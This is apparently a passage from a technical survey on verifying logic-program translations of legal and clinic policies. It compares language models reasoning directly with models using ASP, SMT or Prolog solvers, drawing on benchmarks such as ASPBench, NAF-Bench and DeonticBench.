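Metamorphic testing checks how a new fact changes the answer, because it is often easier to agree on what that change should be than to settle a whole case. Srinivas, Das and colleagues (2023), in *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning*, describe it as comparing an input with a slightly altered version, and recommend it for tax software because there are no trustworthy collections of correct tax returns available. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) reports that such pairs revealed missing eligibility conditions in an open-source tax program. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) uses the method on tax software written by language models, and bases it on the legal principle that similar cases should receive similar rulings.

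For the clinic, a few pairs cover many of the errors in the earlier table:

| First case | Change | Required effect | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| patient only | add consent to release | the ban disappears | "and" for "or", or two names for consent |
| court order | add a suspension | the duty disappears and the ban returns | missing exception to an exception |
| patient only | add consent to treatment | none | two kinds of consent merged |
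| signed refusal | remove the refusal | none | strong negation in the ban |

A script can also test a general statement, such as "adding consent never creates a ban", on every combination of facts without anyone working out the correct answer for any case. But a pair can pass when both of its answers are wrong. For example, a program with no ban passes the last two rows, since nothing changes, but would fail the first two.

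### Translating the program back into English

A lawyer who cannot read ASP can check an English version of the program instead. The appendix on policy translation in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the English version from only the rule, in a logic language called Datalog, and a clause number. The model does not see the original clause, so it cannot repeat what the rule was supposed to mean. The system also numbers every requirement in the policy and links it to the rules that encode it, which reveals any clause or rule that has no counterpart.

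In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model translates a legal rule into logic, translates the result back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. The solver Z3 checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a model identifies the first faulty step and tries to repair it, up to three times. The researchers tested this on 227 rules from two Texas codes, on traffic and wildlife. A separate language model judged how far the English versions had drifted from the original rules. With the full repair system, the drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for rules that failed the check as for rules that passed. Repairs depended on finding the faulty step, which Claude Opus 4.6 did more reliably than GPT-5.2.

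Amrollahi and colleagues warn that two formulas can agree and both be wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) likewise cautions that a successful round trip does not always mean the first translation was correct. With the clinic's ban, for example, a model could describe `-consent(X)` as "a patient who has not consented", then translate those words back into `-consent(X)`. The formulas would match and the English would look right to a lawyer, but the translation of the ban would still be wrong.

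Fixed wording avoids this. ARc generates its English from templates because a language model might add content that is not in the rule. A template for ASP could render `not consent(X)` as "the file does not establish that the patient consented" and `-consent(X)` as "the file establishes that the patient did not consent". A lawyer who read the second sentence in the ban would have reason to object.

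The equivalence check is harder to transfer to ASP. The Texas study used first-order logic, where Z3 can search for a situation in which two formulas differ. Comparing two ASP programs requires covering all the facts that future files may contain.

### Agreement among independent translations

ARc also compares translations made by different models. When a chatbot gives an answer, three models each translate it into premises and a conclusion, and a solver determines how many of the translations support the same claim. At the strictest setting, ARc approves an answer only if all three translations support the same claim and that claim follows from the policy.

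An and colleagues tested this with 1,689 decisions about answers to questions on policy documents:

| | One translation | Three that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 27 | 10 |
| Right answers approved | 317 | 169 |
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Recall | 28.0% | 14.9% |

Soundness here is the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. The share of ARc's approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%, and ARc lost nearly half of its correct approvals. That may suit a bank whose staff can handle the unapproved answers, but it would leave a small clinic with most of its work still to do.

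The three models translate only the answer, and all rely on the same translation of the policy. If that translation gets a clause wrong, all three can produce the same wrong result. A clinic could extend the method by having several models translate the policy too, running every program on the same cases and sending the disagreements to a lawyer. Many disagreements would come from ambiguities in the policy, given how often the human coders of the Copyright Act disagreed. Agreement would be less informative than disagreement, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

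Several hours of human correction to the translation of an airline's refund policy raised soundness from 96.8% to 100% and recall from 25.0% to 45.5% on 62 test questions. The reviewers had held out about a third of these questions from the correction process. A recurring fault was a missed exception. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and much later lists exceptions, such as being denied boarding. The translation included both rules but did not connect them.

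ARc detected this because it uses classical logic. For a passenger who was denied boarding, the two rules imply that a refund is both due and not due, so ARc reported the case as impossible and listed the rules responsible. An ASP program would also fail visibly if it used `refund(X)` and `-refund(X)`, but not if it used two unrelated names. DDL would give no answer about the refund and no warning.

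## Comparison with language models reasoning directly

The clinic could avoid translation and its checks by giving a language model the policy and Ann's file and asking whether the clinic must release the record. This would work only if the model can handle defaults, exceptions and missing information without a solver. Some researchers have tested that ability on its own, and others have compared a model's direct answers with the answers from a program it wrote.

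### Defaults and exceptions in plain language

Early tests used generics, which are statements such as "birds fly" that people accept despite exceptions. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) asked seven open-weight models whether a generic was true, then asked again after adding an exception ("Penguins don't fly"), a supporting example ("Owls fly") or an irrelevant sentence about hoes cutting grass. People still believe that birds fly in all three cases. All seven models agreed with the generics less often after an exception, and four never agreed when the generic was abstract, such as "Birds have property P". Supporting examples also lowered agreement, in one model to less than 10% on the abstract generics.

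Leidinger and colleagues describe the models' response to exceptions as consistent with non-monotonic reasoning. By their own definitions, however, the response seems classical, because they describe a classical reasoner as rejecting "birds fly" on learning about penguins. An assistant that rejected general rules in this way might stop treating the clinic's records as confidential once someone mentioned a patient who had consented.

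A larger study, *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025), found much better results. It tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default inference, using both ordinary and invented words. One pattern is the penguin example, in which the more specific rule overrides the general one, as the clinic's rule about court orders overrides its ban. On the 15 patterns that experts consider uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%.

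Asking the models to reason step by step usually made them less accurate. Among models that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points, although one version of GPT-4o gained 17 points. In their written reasoning, models often treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", or used the standard of deductive proof when the question required only a reasonable inference.

The high scores may also overstate what the models understood. The right answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 80%. The conclusion of the simplest pattern does not follow deductively, but when Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked whether it does, the 28 models answered "yes" about three-quarters of the time on average.

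Two benchmarks from 2026 test longer chains of reasoning. In *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), a model receives facts one at a time and must judge after each one whether a hypothesis still holds. GPT-5.1, without extended reasoning, answered 64.3% of questions correctly in the easier conversations about default rules and 55.1% in the harder ones. Nearly all of the nine models accepted evidence for their previous answer more readily than evidence against it. Several correctly reported that a new fact weakened the hypothesis but failed to change their answer. At the clinic, a model with this weakness could read the letter suspending a court order, identify it as relevant, and still conclude that the clinic must release the record.

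*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve skills in formal argumentation, such as predicting which conclusions change after an update and adding priorities that lead to a required result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fully solved 45.0% of the 1,440 problems, with 57.5% on the first five of the fifteen levels and 35.0% on the last five, where more arguments interact. Qwen3.8 27B solved 39.2% overall. It did much better when an argument's strength depended on its last step (51.1%) than on its weakest link (27.2%). Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026.

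### Doing the solver's work

Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, gave 14 models finished ASP programs and asked them to work out the results themselves. Their benchmark, ASPBench, therefore tests whether a model can apply rules, separately from whether it can translate a policy. It has three tasks, each with 1,000 generated programs:

- **Entailment:** decide whether an atom is true, false or unknown in the program's only answer set.
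- **Verification:** decide whether a given set of atoms is an answer set. The wrong sets differ from a real answer set by a single change.
- **Computation:** write out a complete answer set.

Ren and colleagues also used 47 classic programs, such as Sudoku and map colouring, for the last two tasks. The table shows results for programs in ASP notation. The first two columns are F1 scores averaged over the possible answers, and the others give the share of answer sets that were exactly right:

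| Model | Entailment | Verification | Computation | Computation, classic programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.52 | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.97 | 0.80 | 64.5% | 23.9% |
| o3-mini | 0.98 | 0.86 | 60.0% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 81.7% | 14.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 0.67 | 0.65 | 24.0% | 8.6% |

When Ren and colleagues wrote the same kind of program as English sentences, DeepSeek R1's score for computing answer sets fell from 81.7% to 29.7%. Some of this drop may come from the difficulty of matching English answers to the correct atoms. Negation also made the task harder. On average, the models computed 56.1% of the answer sets correctly for programs without negation and 19.4% for programs with it.

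The most common mistake in the entailment task was answering "unknown" too often. The models gave that answer 47.2% of the time, although it was correct for only 26.6% of the questions. A model with this bias might tell the clinic that it can't determine whether release is forbidden, even though the ban applies by default.

Entailment is the closest of the three tasks to the clinic's problem, because the clinic's policy has one answer set per case and the clerk needs to know about only one act. The best models were already nearly perfect at entailment in 2025. Their lower scores for computing answer sets are less worrying, because one wrong atom out of about 22 makes an answer set wrong even if that atom is irrelevant to the clerk's question.

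### The same models with and without ASP

Ishay and Lee ran a more direct comparison, in which five models answered the same problems alone and by writing ASP programs. Their default-rule problems, with skeptical and credulous questions, come from a benchmark called MultiLogicNMR, and their problems with stated preferences come from one called BoardgameQA. They sampled 200 problems of each of these three kinds. With ASP, the models had the short guide and could revise their programs. Each cell gives accuracy for direct answers, then with ASP:

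| Model | MultiLogicNMR, skeptical | MultiLogicNMR, credulous | BoardgameQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% → 100.0% | 61.0% → 93.8% | 89.8% → 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3% → 98.3% | 36.2% → 98.3% | 93.0% → 94.7% |
| o4-mini | 67.5% → 95.8% | 69.7% → 84.0% | 88.2% → 85.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.3% → 83.8% | 46.8% → 73.5% | 81.0% → 91.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.7% → 74.3% | 51.0% → 55.3% | 71.3% → 44.0% |
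| Average | 59.0% → 90.5% | 52.9% → 81.0% | 84.7% → 82.4% |

ASP helped every model on MultiLogicNMR. Ishay and Lee attribute this to the number of possible outcomes a model has to consider. To answer a skeptical question, the model must check that the conclusion holds in every answer set. A solver can check all of them, while a model that writes out its reasoning may stop after finding one plausible outcome.

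A BoardgameQA problem has a single outcome and an explicit order of priority. Ishay and Lee suggest that the models have learned a routine for such problems and can therefore solve them without a solver. The models may also have seen BoardgameQA during training, because it dates from 2023.

The lower average on BoardgameQA comes mostly from DeepSeek V3, which lost 27 points. V3 could often work out which rule prevailed but had trouble writing a program that produced the same result. Using a solver can therefore lower accuracy for a model that writes poor ASP. The average for the four models trained to reason at length rose from 88.0% to 92.0%.

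### Is classical logic to blame?

With SMT, the models scored about 35% on MultiLogicNMR and 60.1% on BoardgameQA, well below even their scores when answering directly. Ishay and Lee attribute this to SMT's lack of default negation.

However, software can compile many default rules into classical formulas. A standard technique called completion replaces "if" with "if and only if", so that an atom is true exactly when at least one of its rules applies. Suppose the only fact about Ann, apart from her being a patient, is that a court ordered the release of her record. The clinic's program then becomes the following formulas, in which `not` is ordinary classical negation:

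```
obligatory  <->  court_order and not suspended
permitted   <->  consent or obligatory
forbidden   <->  not permitted

court_order.    not consent.    not suspended.
```

A classical solver derives from these formulas that release is obligatory, permitted and not forbidden, as the ASP program does. The software has to add the last line, which states that everything absent from the file is false, because a classical solver assumes nothing about missing facts. If a suspension turns up, the software replaces `not suspended` with `suspended` and runs the solver again. The logic remains monotonic because the software withdraws the old assumption before the solver starts.

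Completion also works for programs with several answer sets. The careless drafter's rules become `release <-> not withhold` and `withhold <-> not release`, which have two classical solutions. These match the program's two answer sets, so an SMT solver can answer both kinds of question in MultiLogicNMR.

Completion is not enough when rules support each other in a circle. Suppose registration at either of two branches of the clinic counts as registration at the other. Completion gives `registered_a <-> registered_b`, which a classical solver can satisfy by making a new patient registered at both branches, even though no fact supports this. An ASP solver excludes that solution because nothing outside the circle supports it. Software can add conditions called loop formulas to exclude it in classical logic too, but some programs need a very large number of them.

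The 35% therefore reflects what five models wrote without a guide to either language, not a limit of classical logic. The results for individual models also suggest that how a model writes the program matters. On BoardgameQA with SMT, o4-mini scored 80.0% and DeepSeek R1 49.5%, although both used the same logic. DeepSeek V3 scored higher with SMT (64.0%) than with ASP without a guide (41.5%).

On the skeptical questions of MultiLogicNMR, by contrast, all five models scored between 32.0% and 38.0% with SMT, so none seems to have used a working method like completion. ASP has a practical advantage here because the model doesn't need such a method. To find out how much the logic itself matters, researchers could compile the models' ASP programs into SMT, or add a short explanation of completion to the SMT prompt.

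### Four readings of "not"

When reasoning directly, DeepSeek R1 did much worse than DeepSeek V3 on MultiLogicNMR's skeptical questions (39.3% against 57.7%) but better on BoardgameQA (81.0% against 71.3%). Weak reasoning alone doesn't explain this well. Some models may have applied the rules competently but used a different standard for when a conclusion follows.

*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply a particular reading of "not" when the prompt specifies it. Its benchmark, NAF-Bench, uses four readings of default negation: credulous reasoning over answer sets, skeptical reasoning over answer sets, the well-founded reading, and SLDNF. The well-founded reading has a third truth value, "undefined", for atoms that the rules leave unsettled. SLDNF is Prolog's search procedure, in which `not p` succeeds if the search for a proof of `p` fails.

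The readings can disagree when predicates depend on each other through `not`. One such program is the careless drafter's pair of rules, under which the clinic releases a record unless it withholds it, and the reverse. Another is an example from Bao and colleagues:

```
a :- b.
b :- not c.
c :- not d.
d :- not b.
```

This program has no answer set, because `b`, `c` and `d` form a loop that no consistent choice can satisfy. The four readings give these results:

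| Reading | Does the clinic release the record? | Is `a` true? |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | yes | no |
| Skeptical | no | yes |
| Well-founded | undefined | undefined |
| SLDNF | the search never ends | the search never ends |

The skeptical "yes" for `a` is a technicality. If there are no answer sets, then no answer set lacks `a`.

The main test contains 120 programs in four groups of 30. In one group all the readings agree, and in the other three a loop makes them differ. Software generated the programs and expressed them as simple English sentences about propositions, and solvers worked out the correct answer under each reading. The models had to answer without a solver:

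| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | SLDNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama3 8B | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% |

The older o4-mini made nearly all its mistakes under the well-founded reading. It correctly inferred that a loop left an atom undefined, then treated the atom as false in the next step. The two weakest models, Llama and DeepSeek, scored 78% and 81% when the readings agreed, but only 30–52% in the groups where the readings differed.

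Some of the weak models' correct answers were also lucky. For the 30 programs without an answer set, Llama gave the right skeptical answer 25 times, but none of its explanations mentioned that there was no answer set. It apparently followed the rules forward without detecting the loop. The correct credulous answer for the same programs is "no", but Llama gave it only twice when Bao and colleagues asked for it.

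When Bao and colleagues left the reading unspecified, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers for all 120 programs. Both gave a definite answer if the program had at least one consistent outcome and all such outcomes agreed, and otherwise answered that it was impossible to determine. This policy is sensible, but it matches none of the four readings exactly, so a clinic that wants skeptical conclusions should ask for them explicitly, even from a very strong model. The choice of reading does not affect the clinic's original program, because that program has no loop and the four readings agree on all programs without loops.

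To test the effect of a solver, Bao and colleagues had the three open-weight models translate 44 further scenarios into logic programs, which a solver then evaluated under the well-founded reading. Accuracy among the answers that the researchers could score rose for all three:

| Model | Direct | With a solver | Scenarios translated into a readable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59% | 95% | 44 of 44 |
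| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 62% | 89% | 38 of 44 |
| Llama3 8B | 49% | 74% | 42 of 44 |

If unreadable answers count as wrong, DeepSeek improves from 45% to 77% and Llama from 48% to 70%. Part of the improvement is possible without a solver. When prompted to work out the value of every atom before answering, Qwen reached 82%, DeepSeek 69% and Llama 62%.

These translations were easier than translating a real policy. The English sentences were already close to the form of rules, so the models did not have to choose predicates, find implied exceptions or supply background knowledge. The experiment shows that a solver helps a weak model that can read the rules but can't apply them. It did not include Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made no mistakes for a solver to correct.

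Perfect scores on 120 programs also don't prove that these two models can handle every program, since the programs in the main test were all about the same size. A harder public version of NAF-Bench adds problems that require searching through many combinations. On that version, Gemma 4 31B, a newer open-weight model, scored 98.7% under the well-founded reading but 77.9% on skeptical questions. Open-weight models have therefore improved a great deal over the three in the main test, but they still have difficulty with search.

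### Direct answers and generated programs on real rules

Real statutes are long, and a model has to find the relevant clause before applying it. *DeonticBench* compares direct answers with generated Prolog programs on US tax law, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Eight general-purpose models answered the hard cases three ways: directly, by writing a program from instructions alone, and by writing a program after seeing solved examples. When writing a program, the model had to translate the relevant rules again for each case, along with the facts.

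The next table averages the results of the eight models. Tax amounts and airline fees use accuracy, and the other rows use F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Task | Hard cases | Direct | Program, instructions only | Program, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax: amount owed | 35 | 25 | 21 | 15 |
| Tax: does a claim follow? | 30 | 54 | 31 | 35 |
| Airline: total fee | 80 | 18 | 9 | 55 |
| Immigration: appeal accepted? | 28 | 49 | 50 | 45 |
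| Housing: yes or no | 78 | 24 | 42 | 42 |

On average, programs helped with housing law, and with airline fees when the model had examples, but direct answers were better on both tax tasks. Results varied widely between models. For the amount of tax owed, o3 scored highest with a program and no examples (44.4%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest when answering directly (41.2%). The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for o3's score runs from about 29% to 60%.

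The gain on airline fees probably has little to do with logic. The cases come from RuleArena, and Xiao and Cai found that its reference answers depend on an unstated convention about which bags travel free. Solved examples could reveal that convention to a model. When models were given examples, all the persistent errors that *DeonticBench* analyses in their airline programs were numerical, a category that includes choosing the best way to count bags.

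The way the researchers selected cases may also favour programs. A language model wrote the reference program for each case, and the researchers discarded the case if two attempts failed to produce the right answer. This removed some cases that are hard to express in Prolog. Direct scores on housing law also average only 24, while a coin toss would score about 50 if the answers were balanced. This suggests that the hard set contains many questions the models tend to get wrong when answering directly.

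The programs also left more cases unanswered because they failed to run, while direct prompting produced more wrong answers. At the clinic, the file goes to a clerk if the program doesn't run, whereas a confident wrong answer could send the record to a newspaper. But many of the generated programs ran and gave wrong results. On housing law, at least 93% of the persistent errors came from applying the wrong rule, which a solver cannot correct.

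### When direct answers are already accurate

If a strong model already applies the clinic's policy correctly, accuracy alone is a weak reason to translate it into a logic program. The other reasons are problem size, repeatability, cost and being able to explain the result.

The case for a solver is strongest when a problem requires search. On logic-grid puzzles of up to 12 × 12, Ishay and Lee's models averaged 24.2% when reasoning directly and 71.3% with ASP. On the largest puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none directly and all of them with ASP, using about 25,000 tokens per puzzle either way. The direct answers also became shorter on average once puzzles exceeded 8 × 8, possibly because the models stopped attempting full solutions. Newer models can probably solve larger puzzles directly, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with size.

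A long policy does not necessarily require search. The clinic's program needs none, because the solver can apply its rules one after another. Bao and colleagues found that longer chains of rules did not consistently lower the accuracy of their open-weight models, though their programs were far shorter than a statute. Search matters more for rules like the airline's, where someone has to choose which bags count as complimentary.

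Repeatability used to be a clear advantage of solvers. When Bao and colleagues put the same rules in four different orders, the open-weight models changed their answers on 54–67% of the questions. The rate was 15% for o4-mini, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the best models are now almost as consistent as a solver on this test. Pairing a language model with a solver also doesn't remove all variation, because the model still has to extract the facts. However, a clinic that translates its policy into a program can still run that same program for years, while a system that reasons directly with a language model may behave differently each time the provider replaces the model.

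Whether translating a policy saves money depends on how often an organization uses it. In the airline test of Policy-as-Logic, each query used about 10,500 fewer tokens than a direct answer. At that rate, a translation that took a million tokens to write and test would save as many tokens as it used after about 95 queries. Having a lawyer check the program would probably cost far more than the tokens. An airline with thousands of passengers a day could recover that expense quickly, but a small clinic with two requests a month might never do so.

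A solver can also show which rules and facts produced a conclusion. A language model can write an explanation too, but the explanation may not support the answer. Bao and colleagues used software to find checkable statements in the models' explanations and compare them with the solver's results. Among the correct answers they could check, the explanation contradicted those results in 14% of cases for Qwen, 23% for DeepSeek and 39% for Llama. The software found no contradictions in 724 explanations by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but about half of those models' correct answers contained nothing it could check.

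Even a strong model's explanation can omit a necessary step. In one sample answer, with no reading specified, GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that one atom in a loop of four was false and derived the right conclusion from that. The conclusion also holds if the atom is true, but the explanation omits that case. If Ann's lawyer asked why the clinic had released her record, an explanation with such a gap would be hard to defend. With an ASP program that derives `obligatory(ann)`, the clinic can at least cite the court order, the rule that applied and the absence of a recorded suspension, and the lawyer can dispute any of the three.
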